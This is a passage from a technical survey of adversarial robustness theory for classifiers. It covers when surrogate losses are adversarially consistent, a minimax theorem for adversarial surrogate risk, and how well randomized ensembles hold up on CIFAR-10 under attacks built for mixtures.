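Awasthi and colleagues first extended the negative result on convex losses to generalized linear models and to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, the result covers losses evaluated at the worst point in the ball, as in adversarial training. The ramp loss $\phi_\rho$, also evaluated at the worst point, is calibrated for these networks if their output weights are unbounded.

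Meunier and colleagues object that this work counts a score of 0 as an error for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary, because when both labels are equally likely, the zero function minimizes the surrogate risk but is always wrong. The objection is correct, but the conclusion for one-layer networks still holds, because such a network can change sign within the ball, and scaling its output toward zero gives a sequence that behaves like $f_n$.

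Awasthi and colleagues then proved that no continuous loss of the form $\phi(yf(x))$, including the ramp loss, is adversarially consistent for linear classifiers, even if $\phi$ is decreasing and training uses the worst point in the ball. This is compatible with the guarantee for all measurable functions, because the proof of that guarantee uses a best classifier whose only scores are $\rho$ and $-\rho$. A linear function cannot be limited to two scores, since its score grows with distance from the boundary.

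In one experiment, the inputs are evenly spread around the unit circle and the adversary's budget is 0.71. The labels follow the sign of the first coordinate, except that a quarter of those in the upper left quadrant are flipped to +1. The best linear classifier has its weight vector at 45° and an adversarial risk of 0.500. Training with the hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses gave vectors at 7° or 8°, with risks of about 0.526, even though the ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated here and the other two are not.

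Training can also fail when a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. In another experiment, the two classes lie on vertical line segments 0.109 to either side of the origin, and the budget is 0.1. A vertical boundary has adversarial risk 0, but training with the four losses gave classifiers with risks of 7% to 8%. Tilting the boundary increases many of the scores, which lowers the surrogate loss even though some points become vulnerable. Training with a ramp loss narrow enough to be zero at every data point did find a perfectly robust classifier. This agrees with a theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which guarantees success for a calibrated loss if the set of functions contains a classifier with no adversarial risk and a function that minimizes surrogate risk over all measurable functions.

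*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies explicit bounds on the excess adversarial risk within a set of functions. It shows that, under mild conditions on the set, no useful bound exists for convex losses or the sigmoid loss evaluated at the worst point in the ball. It proves bounds for the ramp loss with linear classifiers and one-layer networks. These bounds include an extra term, the minimizability gap, which measures how much the learner loses by using one function for all inputs instead of the best function in the set for each input. Because of this term, the bounds can hold for linear classifiers even though no continuous loss is consistent for them.

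### Calibration for all measurable functions

Meunier and colleagues removed the restriction on the learner. They proved that an adversarially calibrated loss must be calibrated without an adversary, and that a score of 0 must not minimize its expected value when both labels are equally likely. These two conditions are also sufficient if the loss is decreasing, and strictly decreasing near 0. They rule out all convex losses, the unshifted sigmoid and the symmetric ramp, but allow shifted versions of the sigmoid and ramp.

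Meunier and colleagues conjectured that the shifted losses are also consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed later proved. Meunier and colleagues proved only that minimizing such a loss gives the lowest possible error rate against an optimal attack fixed in advance. This makes the classifier a best response to the attack, but an equilibrium also requires the attack to be a best response to the classifier. In the one-point example, leaving the data at $z$ is an optimal attack, and $f_n$ is a best response to it with error rate 1/2. But that attack is not a best response to $f_n$, because the adversary can raise the error rate to 1.

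### What this means for cross-entropy training

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a principled loss may explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean data. For the usual image data, this explanation is doubtful. A cross-entropy classifier can make an error only where it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss there is at least $\log 2$. So for any number of classes,

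$$R_\varepsilon(f)\le\frac{\text{adversarial cross-entropy risk}}{\log 2}.$$

If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a sufficiently flexible classifier can bring the right-hand side, and therefore its adversarial risk, arbitrarily close to zero. Meunier and colleagues proved a similar result for every two-class loss that is calibrated without an adversary, whenever some classifier has zero adversarial risk. By the distances that Dai and colleagues measured, CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart at the usual budgets. A network that makes many errors on those images under attack therefore has a high adversarial cross-entropy, so its training has not come close to the minimum.

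Overlapping classes also cause less trouble when the labels are unbalanced. In the single-point example, if 60% of the data at $z$ have label +1, the lowest adversarial hinge risk is 0.8, while any function that changes sign within the ball has a risk of at least 1. Training that gets within 0.2 of the optimum therefore produces a function that doesn't change sign within the ball. With 51% of one label, training would have to get within 0.02 to guarantee this.

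For spread-out data, the balance of labels after an optimal attack is the important factor. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the distribution in the counterexample "fairly atypical". She proves that if one label stays more common by a fixed margin at almost every attacked input, the excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. She also gives a distribution-dependent bound for any convex loss that is consistent for the distribution. Whether these bounds are the best possible is an open question.

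When the data have a density, typical convex losses are consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This can depend on the budget. For two equally common classes with normal distributions of equal variance, according to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, these losses are consistent exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means. With means 1 and −1, adversarial training with the logistic loss is consistent at a budget of 0.5 but not at a budget of 1, where the adversary can make the two classes coincide so that both labels are equally likely at every point, as in the counterexample. If the two distributions instead have the same mean and different variances, the losses are consistent at every budget. For some other distributions, they are inconsistent at every positive budget,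 even though the best classifier without an adversary is unique.

### More than two classes

With three classes, cross-entropy can fail even when each data point has only one possible label. In the triangle with a budget of 1.1, the adversarial cross-entropy risk is $-\tfrac13\sum_i\log q_i$, where $q_i$ is again the lowest probability the classifier assigns to the correct label within reach of corner $i$. Any two of the $q_i$ sum to at most 1, so the unique optimum is $q_1=q_2=q_3=1/2$, with risk $\log 2$.

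These are the probabilities of the best randomized classifier, which has ties at the midpoints. A slight change in the probabilities can break the ties so that the classifier that picks the most likely label has risk 1, while the cross-entropy barely changes. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore finds the best randomized classifier here, but not necessarily a good deterministic one.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) propose smooth adversarial losses related to cross-entropy for any number of classes in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*. They prove bounds for sets of functions that treat all labels alike and can keep the labels' scores at least $\rho$ apart throughout the ball around any input. They also report better results than TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Their bounds include minimizability gaps, which can be large under attack even if the learner may use any function. In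 the triangle, a classifier can protect any one corner completely, so the gap for the adversarial 0-1 loss is 2/3, the entire risk of the best deterministic classifier. The bound therefore does not ensure that minimizing the new loss brings the risk down to 2/3.

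## A minimax theorem for training losses

Adversarial training is also a zero-sum game. The learner picks a score function $f$, the adversary picks an attack, and the payoff is the average surrogate loss on the attacked data. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that with two classes and no restriction on $f$, this game has an exact equilibrium in which the learner does not randomize. The theorem also explains why a loss's value at a score of 0 determines whether it is adversarially consistent.

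### The learner's problem and the adversary's problem

As before, let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the parts of the data with label +1 and label −1. A learner who moves first solves the primal problem

$$\inf_f\ \int\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x')\big)\,dP_+(x)+\int\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(-f(x')\big)\,dP_-(x).$$

An adversary who moves first picks two attacked distributions, $Q_+$ and $Q_-$, each reachable by moving mass by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\eta_Q(x)$ be the share of label +1 among the attacked data at $x$. The learner can now choose the best score at each point separately, which costs

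$$C^*(\eta)=\inf_a\big[\eta\,\phi(a)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-a)\big].$$

The adversary therefore solves the dual problem

$$\sup_{Q_+,\,Q_-}\ \int C^*\big(\eta_Q(x)\big)\,d(Q_++Q_-)(x).$$

The theorem states that the two problems have the same value and that both have solutions. The loss must be nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, never increase with the score, and tend to 0 as the score grows. The hinge, logistic and ramp losses meet these conditions. The inputs can have any distribution on Euclidean space, with any norm. Scores are allowed to be infinite because the best logistic score is infinite where only one label occurs.

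A function $f^*$ and an attack $Q^*$ are both optimal exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

- $Q^*$ is a worst attack on $f^*$. For each label, the average loss on the attacked data equals the average worst-case loss on the original data.
- $f^*$ is a best response to $Q^*$. At almost every attacked point, its average loss is $C^*(\eta^*)$, where $\eta^*$ is the share of label +1 there.

When the saddle-point conditions hold, no mixture of score functions has a lower adversarial surrogate risk than the best single function, because an adversary who moves first gets the same value whether or not the learner can mix. This is true even for nonconvex losses.

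The two normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and a budget of 0.5 make the conditions easy to check. Shifting each class by 0.5 toward the other gives means of 0.5 and −0.5, so $\eta^*(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The best logistic score is $\log(\eta^*/(1-\eta^*))=x$. Since this score increases with $x$, the shift is a worst attack on it, and both conditions hold. Without an adversary, the best score would be $2x$. The same attack is optimal for other losses:

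| Loss | $C^*(\eta)$ | Optimal score | Lowest adversarial surrogate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | 1 or −1, with the sign of $x$ | 0.617 |
| Logistic | $-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$ | $x$ | 0.58 |
| Exponential, $e^{-a}$ | $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ | $x/2$ | 0.88 |
| Ramp | $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | $\rho$ or $-\rho$, with the sign of $x$ | 0.309 |

For the hinge loss, the adversary's objective is twice its objective in the 0-1 game, so the lowest adversarial hinge risk is twice the lowest adversarial risk. For the logistic loss, $C^*$ is the entropy of the label, so the adversary tries to make the label as hard as possible to predict from the attacked input.

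Frank and Niles-Weed proved that there is always an attack that is optimal for every loss, and that every optimal attack is a worst attack on every optimal function. They suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, but the explanation is weak for the usual image data. On CIFAR-10 training images at the usual perturbation budgets, the lowest adversarial risk is practically zero. When it is exactly zero, every attack is optimal, including doing nothing, so the theorem does not explain why two imperfect networks would share a weakness.

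The adversary does not need to randomize either if both classes have densities and the norm is strictly convex, like the Euclidean norm, because some optimal attack is then a deterministic map. Frank and Niles-Weed leave open whether this also holds for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### How the proof avoids compactness

The duality theorem for mixtures relies on averaging the defender's strategies. Averaging scores doesn't work for a loss like the ramp, which is not convex. The set of score functions is also not compact, so a sequence of ever better functions may have no convergent subsequence.

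Frank and Niles-Weed first give the learner more options. At each point $x$, the learner now picks two nonnegative losses, $h_+(x)$ and $h_-(x)$, one for each label. The only constraint is that $\eta h_++(1-\eta)h_-\ge C^*(\eta)$ for every $\eta$. A score $a$ gives the pair $(\phi(a),\phi(-a))$, and a random score gives a pair of expected losses that also satisfies the constraint. The enlarged problem is in effect the game with a randomized learner, and it is convex.

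For data in a bounded region, the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem from convex analysis turns this minimum over functions into a maximum over measures. The theorem requires convexity and a point where the objective is continuous, but not compactness, and it guarantees that the maximum is attained. The maximum is over exactly the reachable measures, because $Q$ is reachable from $P$ if and only if, for every bounded continuous function $f$, the average of $f$ under $Q$ is at most the average under $P$ of the maximum of $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of each point.

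On an unbounded space, the theorem would produce ordinary measures only for functions that vanish at infinity, but such functions violate the constraint far from the origin. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore truncate the data at a large radius and let the radius grow.

The proof that the learner's problem has a solution starts with the exponential loss, which has a single best score for each $\eta$. Any sequence of pairs $(h_+,h_-)$ whose risk approaches the minimum gets ever closer to satisfying the two optimality conditions. Along some subsequence, the losses therefore converge at almost every attacked point, and so do the worst-case losses at the original data points. The functions may keep fluctuating elsewhere, but taking the lower limit of the losses for one label and the upper limit for the other still gives an optimal pair.

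This solution gives every point $x$ within reach of the data a number $\hat\eta(x)$, and this number equals $\eta^*(x)$ wherever the attack puts data. An optimal attack moves each +1 input to a point within reach where $\hat\eta$ is lowest, and each −1 input to one where it is highest. For any other loss, the best score never decreases as $\eta$ rises. The same attack is therefore also a worst attack on the function that gives each $x$ the best score for $\hat\eta(x)$. This function is an ordinary score function, so the learner does no better with the extra options than without them.

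### The test for consistency

For continuous losses, Frank and Niles-Weed later used the minimax theorem to prove that a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$C^*(\tfrac12)<\phi(0).$$

This is the earlier comparison between the lowest average loss for equally likely labels and the loss at a score of 0. The hinge and logistic losses fail the test because the two values are equal. The ramp loss passes because its lowest average loss is $\tfrac12$, while its loss at a score of 0 is 1.

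The one-point counterexample shows that a loss with equality fails. For the other direction, let $f_n$ be score functions whose adversarial surrogate risk approaches the minimum, and let $Q^*$ be an optimal attack. The surrogate risk of $f_n$ on $Q^*$ lies between the minimum and the adversarial surrogate risk of $f_n$, so it also approaches the minimum. Hence, for large $n$, $f_n$ is nearly a best response to $Q^*$ in surrogate loss, and $Q^*$ is nearly a worst attack on $f_n$ in the same loss.

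The proof has to transfer these two facts to the 0-1 loss. As in the counterexample, the difficulty is scores close to 0. A score of 0 has expected loss $\phi(0)$ whatever the label probabilities are, while the best score has expected loss at most $C^*(\tfrac12)$. If $\phi$ passes the test, the expected loss of scores near 0 therefore exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount, so $f_n$ can use them on only a vanishing share of the attacked data.

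If $Q^*$ moves a +1 input to a point with a clearly positive score, the loss there is clearly below $\phi(0)$. Except on a vanishing share of the data, the largest loss within the adversary's reach is almost the same, so it is also below $\phi(0)$. Every point within reach then has a positive score, and the adversary cannot fool $f_n$ on that input. In the limit, $Q^*$ is therefore also a worst attack on $f_n$ under 0-1 loss.

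### When convex losses work anyway

For a convex loss like the hinge or logistic, scores near 0 are close to optimal only where the two labels are almost equally likely. The proof therefore still works if some optimal attack leaves no data at points where the labels are equally likely. This covers the 60/40 version of the one-point example, in which both labels are at the same point and neither has a density. The condition applies to the data after the attack. If the +1 data are at 0.5, the −1 data are at −0.5 and the classes are equally common, the original label is certain at each point, but an adversary with a budget of 1 can make the labels equally likely wherever there is data.

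When the data have a density, ties are absent if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* uses this to prove that uniqueness is also necessary for consistency. The regions $\{\hat\eta>\tfrac12\}$ and $\{\hat\eta\ge\tfrac12\}$ are both optimal. If uniqueness fails, some region between them is not optimal. Giving the tied points inside that region a score of $1/n$ and the other tied points $-1/n$ brings the surrogate risk to its minimum as $n$ grows, while the adversarial risk stays at that of the suboptimal region.

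No general conditions for uniqueness are known. The paper shows how to check uniqueness for many distributions on a line, but gives no general method for higher dimensions.

### How far the adversarial risk can lag behind

Consistency only concerns the limit. Frank bounds the excess adversarial risk of a function whose surrogate risk is still above the minimum. Suppose that after some optimal attack for the surrogate loss, $|\eta^*-\tfrac12|\ge\alpha$ at almost every attacked point, and that $C^*(\tfrac12-\alpha)<\phi(0)$. Then

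$$R_\varepsilon(f)-\inf_g R_\varepsilon(g)\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)-\inf_g R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(g)}{\phi(0)-C^*(\tfrac12-\alpha)}.$$

A loss that passes the consistency test can use $\alpha=0$, which gives a bound for every distribution.

The factor of about 2.62 comes from splitting the inputs that $f$ classifies correctly at the attacked point, but not everywhere within the attacker's reach, into two cases by their score at the attacked point. If the score is large, the worst-case loss must be much higher than the loss at that point. If the score is small, $f$ incurs a fixed excess loss on the attacked data. Frank sets the boundary between large and small scores so that both cases give the same constant.

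In the one-point example where 60% of the labels are +1, $\alpha=0.1$ and the best possible constant is easy to compute. A function that changes sign within the adversary's reach has an excess adversarial risk of 0.6, and its excess surrogate risk can be as low as $\phi(0)-C^*(0.4)$.

| Loss | $\phi(0)-C^*(0.4)$ | Frank's constant | Best possible constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.200 | 13 | 3 |
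| Logistic | 0.020 | 130 | 30 |
| Ramp | 0.600 | 4.4 | 1 |

The bound is about four times too large here, but it ranks the losses correctly. As the margin shrinks, the constant grows like $1/\alpha$ for the hinge loss and like $1/\alpha^2$ for the logistic loss.

In the example with two normal distributions, the labels are nearly tied close to 0, so there is no fixed margin. Frank gives another bound for this case, which depends on how much attacked data lie near a tie. If $z$ is the excess hinge risk, the bound shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{z\log(1/z)}$. With means 1 and −1 and a budget of 0.5, the bound falls below 0.69, the largest possible excess adversarial risk, only when $z$ is below about 0.0007. For the logistic loss, the bound shrinks even more slowly, roughly like the fourth root of $z$.

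The constants are loose, but no bound for the hinge loss can do better than a square root here. For small $s$, replacing the optimal scores of 1 and −1 on inputs between $-s$ and $s$ with scores very close to 0 that keep changing sign raises the hinge risk by about $0.18s^2$ and the adversarial risk by about $0.35s$. With $s=0.1$, the increases are 0.0018 and 0.036. Without an adversary, the excess error rate never exceeds the excess hinge risk. With one, a small excess hinge risk can accompany a much larger excess adversarial risk, even where the hinge loss remains consistent.

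### Averaging parameters instead of mixing

The duality gap is zero for deterministic classifiers if the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex. Meunier and colleagues proved this in an appendix with a simpler argument, which also applies to restricted sets of classifiers.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. Let $\mu$ be a mixture over parameters $\theta$, and let $\bar\theta$ be their average. Then for every labeled input,

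$$\ell\big((x,y),\bar\theta\big)\le\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\ell\big((x,y),\theta\big).$$

Since this holds at every point the adversary can reach, it also holds for the worst-case losses. The single classifier $\bar\theta$ therefore does at least as well as the mixture, and the zero gap for mixtures carries over to deterministic classifiers. The duality theorem for mixtures assumes a bounded loss, so the argument needs bounded parameters and inputs. A convex loss bounded over all parameter values must be constant.

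The four-point example shows why this does not settle the 0-1 game. Averaging the parameters of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives the linear classifier $\operatorname{sign}(0.565t+0.537)$, whose boundary is horizontal. This classifier is safe at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-2)$ but misclassifies both upper points.

| | Even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial hinge risk | 1.30 | 1.30 |
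| Adversarial risk (0-1 loss) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Under hinge loss, the defender loses nothing by averaging the classifiers' parameters instead of mixing the classifiers. Averaging gives up the mixture's whole advantage under 0-1 loss, however, and no other linear classifier recovers it. Jensen's inequality does not apply there because the 0-1 loss is not convex in the parameters. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that their convex result has narrow scope because no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack.

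Neural networks fall outside the result even when they train with a convex loss, because the loss is convex in the network's output but not in its weights. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,u_1x)+v_2\max(0,u_2x).$$

With $u=v=(1,-1)$, the network computes $f(x)=x$. Setting $u=v=(-1,1)$ swaps the two units and leaves the function unchanged. The average of the two sets of weights is zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0. On an input $x=1$ with label +1, the hinge loss is 0 for both original networks and 1 for the averaged one.

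Averaging the networks' outputs would make Jensen's inequality applicable again, but would take as much extra computation per input as a vote. The theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed avoids this problem only because its learner may use any measurable function. For networks of a fixed size, mixing may therefore lower even the adversarial surrogate risk.

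## Computing and testing mixtures of classifiers

To build a mixture of networks, the defender must train the networks and choose the probability of using each one. For a fixed set of networks, choosing the probabilities is a convex problem, with an error bound that depends on the quality of the attack. Training the networks has no such guarantee, and the first large gains researchers reported from it disappeared under a better attack.

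### Choosing the weights

Suppose the defender already has $L$ classifiers and a set of training examples. A mixture's error rate under a fixed attack is linear in its weights. The adversarial risk is the largest of these error rates over all attacks, so it is convex in the weights and every local minimum is a global minimum.

Meunier and colleagues minimize it with a projected subgradient method. The method starts from equal weights and repeats three steps:

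1. Attack every training example, given the current weights.
2. Record each member's average loss on the attacked examples.
3. Lower each weight by a small multiple of that member's loss, then move to the nearest list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

Take the earlier example with three classifiers, where the best weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and the lowest risk is 3/8. On the first half of the data, the adversary can fool either classifier 1 or both of the others. On the second half, it can fool either classifier 2 or classifier 3. With a multiple of 0.1, and with ties going to classifier 2, the method runs as follows:

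| Round | Weights | Fools on first half | Fools on second half | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.383, 0.283, 0.333 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.433, 0.283, 0.283 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.483, 0.233, 0.283 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.533, 0.233, 0.233 | 1 | 2 | 0.383 |
| 5 | 0.517, 0.217, 0.267 | 1 | 3 | 0.392 |

In round 4 the first weight overshoots 1/2, and the adversary switches to attacking classifier 1. The risk does not fall in every round, so the defender keeps the best mixture found so far.

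Meunier and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds, with a suitable step size, the training risk of the best mixture exceeds the optimum by at most

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for the 0-1 loss, and $\delta$ bounds the error of the attack, meaning that each member's recorded loss must be within $\delta$ of its loss under an exact worst attack. With three classifiers and an exact attack, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 120,000 rounds. The example used a larger step and reached an error below 0.01 in four rounds.

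The stated condition on the attack can be weakened. The attack only needs to come within $\delta$ of the greatest possible damage to the current mixture, even if it fools different members than the worst attack would. This is enough because every mixture's adversarial risk is at least as high as its loss under that attack.

The same run also provides a strategy for the adversary, who picks one of the $T$ attacks at random. If every member has an error rate of at least $r$ against this random attack, no mixture of the members can have a risk below $r$. The two strategies form an approximate equilibrium when $r$ is close to the risk of the mixture. In the example, the adversary's optimal strategy on the first half of the data fools classifier 1 three quarters of the time and the other two together the rest of the time. On the second half, it fools one of the other two, chosen with equal probability.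 Every member then has an error rate of 3/8.

Dbouk and Shanbhag use nearly the same method, but with step sizes proportional to $1/t$ in round $t$. They prove that their version converges to the best weights if the attack is exact. Their bound shrinks like $1/\log T$, much more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$.

### Replacing the worst case by a soft maximum

The difficult step is the attack. Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation is usually NP-hard, so they also propose a version that needs only random sampling. For each input, it draws $m$ points $u_1,\dots,u_m$ from the allowed region and replaces the maximum loss by

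$$\beta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{\ell_j/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the mixture's expected loss at $u_j$. This soft maximum comes from adding an entropy term to the adversary's objective, which rewards it for spreading its attack over many points. As $\beta$ shrinks, the formula approaches the largest sampled loss. It is smooth and convex in the weights, so an accelerated gradient method converges at a rate of $1/T^2$.

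Choosing $\beta$ is difficult when successful perturbations are rare. Suppose 1% of the allowed region fools a classifier, so its worst-case loss is 1. With enough samples, the soft maximum is about 0.54 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.95 for $\beta=0.01$. But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 in the first case and more than $10^{43}$ in the second. For images, the share of the region that contains near-worst perturbations can be far smaller than 1%, and random sampling may never find any.

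Meunier and colleagues tested both versions in the plane with ten random linear classifiers, using 1,000 sampled points per input as the attack. The best mixture had a lower risk than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. In a similar experiment, *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* found that methods that only reweight random linear classifiers did much worse than those that also train them.

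### Training the members

Pinot and colleagues proposed boosted adversarial training, which builds a mixture of two networks. The first comes from ordinary adversarial training. The defender then creates adversarial examples against it and trains the second network on them in the standard way. This procedure is modeled on their theorem about mixing a classifier with the best response to its attack. The second network was easy to fool because it never trained against attacks on itself.

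Meunier and colleagues alternate between training the mixture's members and updating their weights. At each step, they perturb a batch of images to fool the current mixture, then train one randomly chosen member on the perturbed images. They update the weights from time to time. With a single member, this is ordinary adversarial training.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* introduced a third method, FRAT (Fully Randomized Adversarial Training). In every round, FRAT updates each classifier in the mixture with a gradient step on the attacked data and gives more weight to classifiers with lower loss. The attacker also randomizes by adding random noise to PGD's gradient steps, so that it samples from a distribution that favors high-loss perturbations.

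The paper proves that a continuous-time version of FRAT converges to a mixed equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly like $1/T$ after time $T$. The proof concerns a distribution over all possible parameter settings, which must initially give some weight to every region of the parameter space. It also requires the gradient steps to become so small that each classifier moves a total distance of only about $1/T$. Convergence therefore comes almost entirely from reweighting classifiers that were there from the start. The experiments use only two to four networks and rely mainly on gradient steps, so the theorem provides little information about whether those networks reach an equilibrium.

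### What remains guaranteed for neural networks

For a fixed set of networks, the adversarial risk is still convex in the weights, and the best weights do at least as well as the best single network. The error bound still holds, but nobody knows how large $\delta$ is, because PGD gives no bound on how far its perturbations are from the worst ones.

Errors in the attack always make a mixture look more robust than it is, because any attack gives a lower bound on the mixture's adversarial risk and so an upper bound on its accuracy under attack. Showing that a mixture is robust requires a proof that no other perturbation is more effective. A poor attack may also lead the method to give weight to a network that makes the mixture worse.

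No comparable bound exists for training the classifiers in the mixture. A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so gradient steps may end far from the best network. The weight updates can use the 0-1 loss because they require only error rates. Training requires a surrogate loss, and convex surrogates can be inconsistent under attack. All the guarantees for the weights also cover only the training data, so the risk on new images may be higher.

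### The first results on CIFAR-10

Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value. In their main comparison, adversarial training reached 42%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the mixture reached 40% and adversarial training 26%. The mixture's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower than that of adversarial training, at 80% compared with 83%.

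The test was careful by the standards of the time. The attack, a version of PGD, used both networks and their exact weights and ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. Pinot and colleagues also warned that they had no certified guarantee and that better attacks had always appeared in the past.

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks and tested them with stronger attacks adapted to mixtures. Mixing raised accuracy under attack by a little over one percentage point compared with a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They reported the better of two runs for each setup and said that the amount of computation the experiments required made precise conclusions difficult.

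### Why the attack missed errors

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test of boosted adversarial training and found that the usual attack, which maximizes the average of the members' training losses, is badly suited to mixtures. For linear classifiers, each step of this attack is the same as a step against a single combined classifier, which may not be in the mixture.

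The four-point example shows how this can fail. The point $(0,-2)$ has label −1, and the adversary can fool $f_1$ by moving it up and to the right or $f_2$ by moving it up and to the left. In the average logistic loss, the horizontal effects cancel, and the worst perturbation is straight up to $(0,-1)$. Both classifiers have a score of −0.028 there, so both are still correct. This attack would give an estimate of 1/6 for the mixture's adversarial risk, which is actually 1/4.

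An attack on a mixture should aim to lower its expected accuracy, so searching more thoroughly for the highest average loss doesn't help. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, giving the usual attack ten random restarts made it slightly less effective. Their attack, ARC, considers the members one at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For mixtures of two-class linear classifiers, they proved that when all members are correct on an input, ARC finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists.

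They trained new mixtures by Pinot and colleagues' procedure and tested them with both attacks. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 were:

| Network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, usual attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

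Every mixture appeared to gain at least 8 points over the single network but actually lost at least 3. For the ResNet-20 mixture, the usual attack missed the worst case by at least 20 percentage points. A search using that attack also chose the wrong weights, putting about 90% on the first network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag tested different weights with ARC, using the first network all the time worked best.

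The same pattern appeared on three other data sets, including ImageNet, where a mixture's accuracy fell from 35.9% to 19.5%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also mixed three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations aimed at the others but none of those aimed at itself. The mixture's accuracy was 43.4% under the usual attack and 14.9% under ARC. So three networks can resist one another's adversarial examples and still share many weaknesses that an adversary can find.

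### Smaller gains that survived

The FRAT paper compared all three training methods with a pair of strong attacks, one on cross-entropy and one on the difference between the highest scores. These are its results on CIFAR-10, with four networks for the last two methods:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy attack only | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.6% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
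| Boosted adversarial training | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| FRAT | 81.6% | 52.1% | 49.4% |

Boosted adversarial training does best against the cross-entropy attack and worst against the two attacks combined, which agrees with Dbouk and Shanbhag's finding. The small gain that Meunier and colleagues reported did not reappear on CIFAR-10, although their method gained up to one point on CIFAR-100. FRAT gained 1.8 points, but this may be too high because both attacks are gradient attacks of a kind that can miss errors in a mixture, and the comparison does not include the ARC attack.

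Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, adds networks one at a time. The first comes from adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and then trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. This is the main difference from boosted adversarial training, and it keeps the new network from becoming easy to attack. BARRE also recomputes the mixture weights as training proceeds.

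They tested BARRE with ARC and compared it with a simple alternative, which is to train several networks independently by adversarial training and mix them:

| Network | Members | Single network | Independent training | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

These gains are more believable than the earlier ones because they were measured with an attack designed for mixtures. But most of the gain comes from having several robust networks, since independent training provides 2.7 of the 3.4 points for ResNet-18. ARC is also approximate, and it may miss more errors in a mixture than in a single network.

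The gains are far below the theoretical limit. Four networks that each have a risk of about 0.51 could in principle form a mixture with a risk of 0.13, or 87% accuracy. With two ResNet-18 networks, BARRE reached 50.5% accuracy. If the second network is as robust as the first, the formula for two members implies that the matching penny gap is nonzero on only about 4% of the images, where the adversary can fool either network but not both at once.

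### Comparison with the best deterministic networks

The strongest deterministic networks are much more accurate under attack than any of these mixtures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, which average 53.4% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255. The best reaches 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. It is a large network, WideResNet-94-16, with a modification from *MeanSparse* (2024) that adjusts the network's internal features after training. Against 50-step PGD, this modification alone raised the network's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%.

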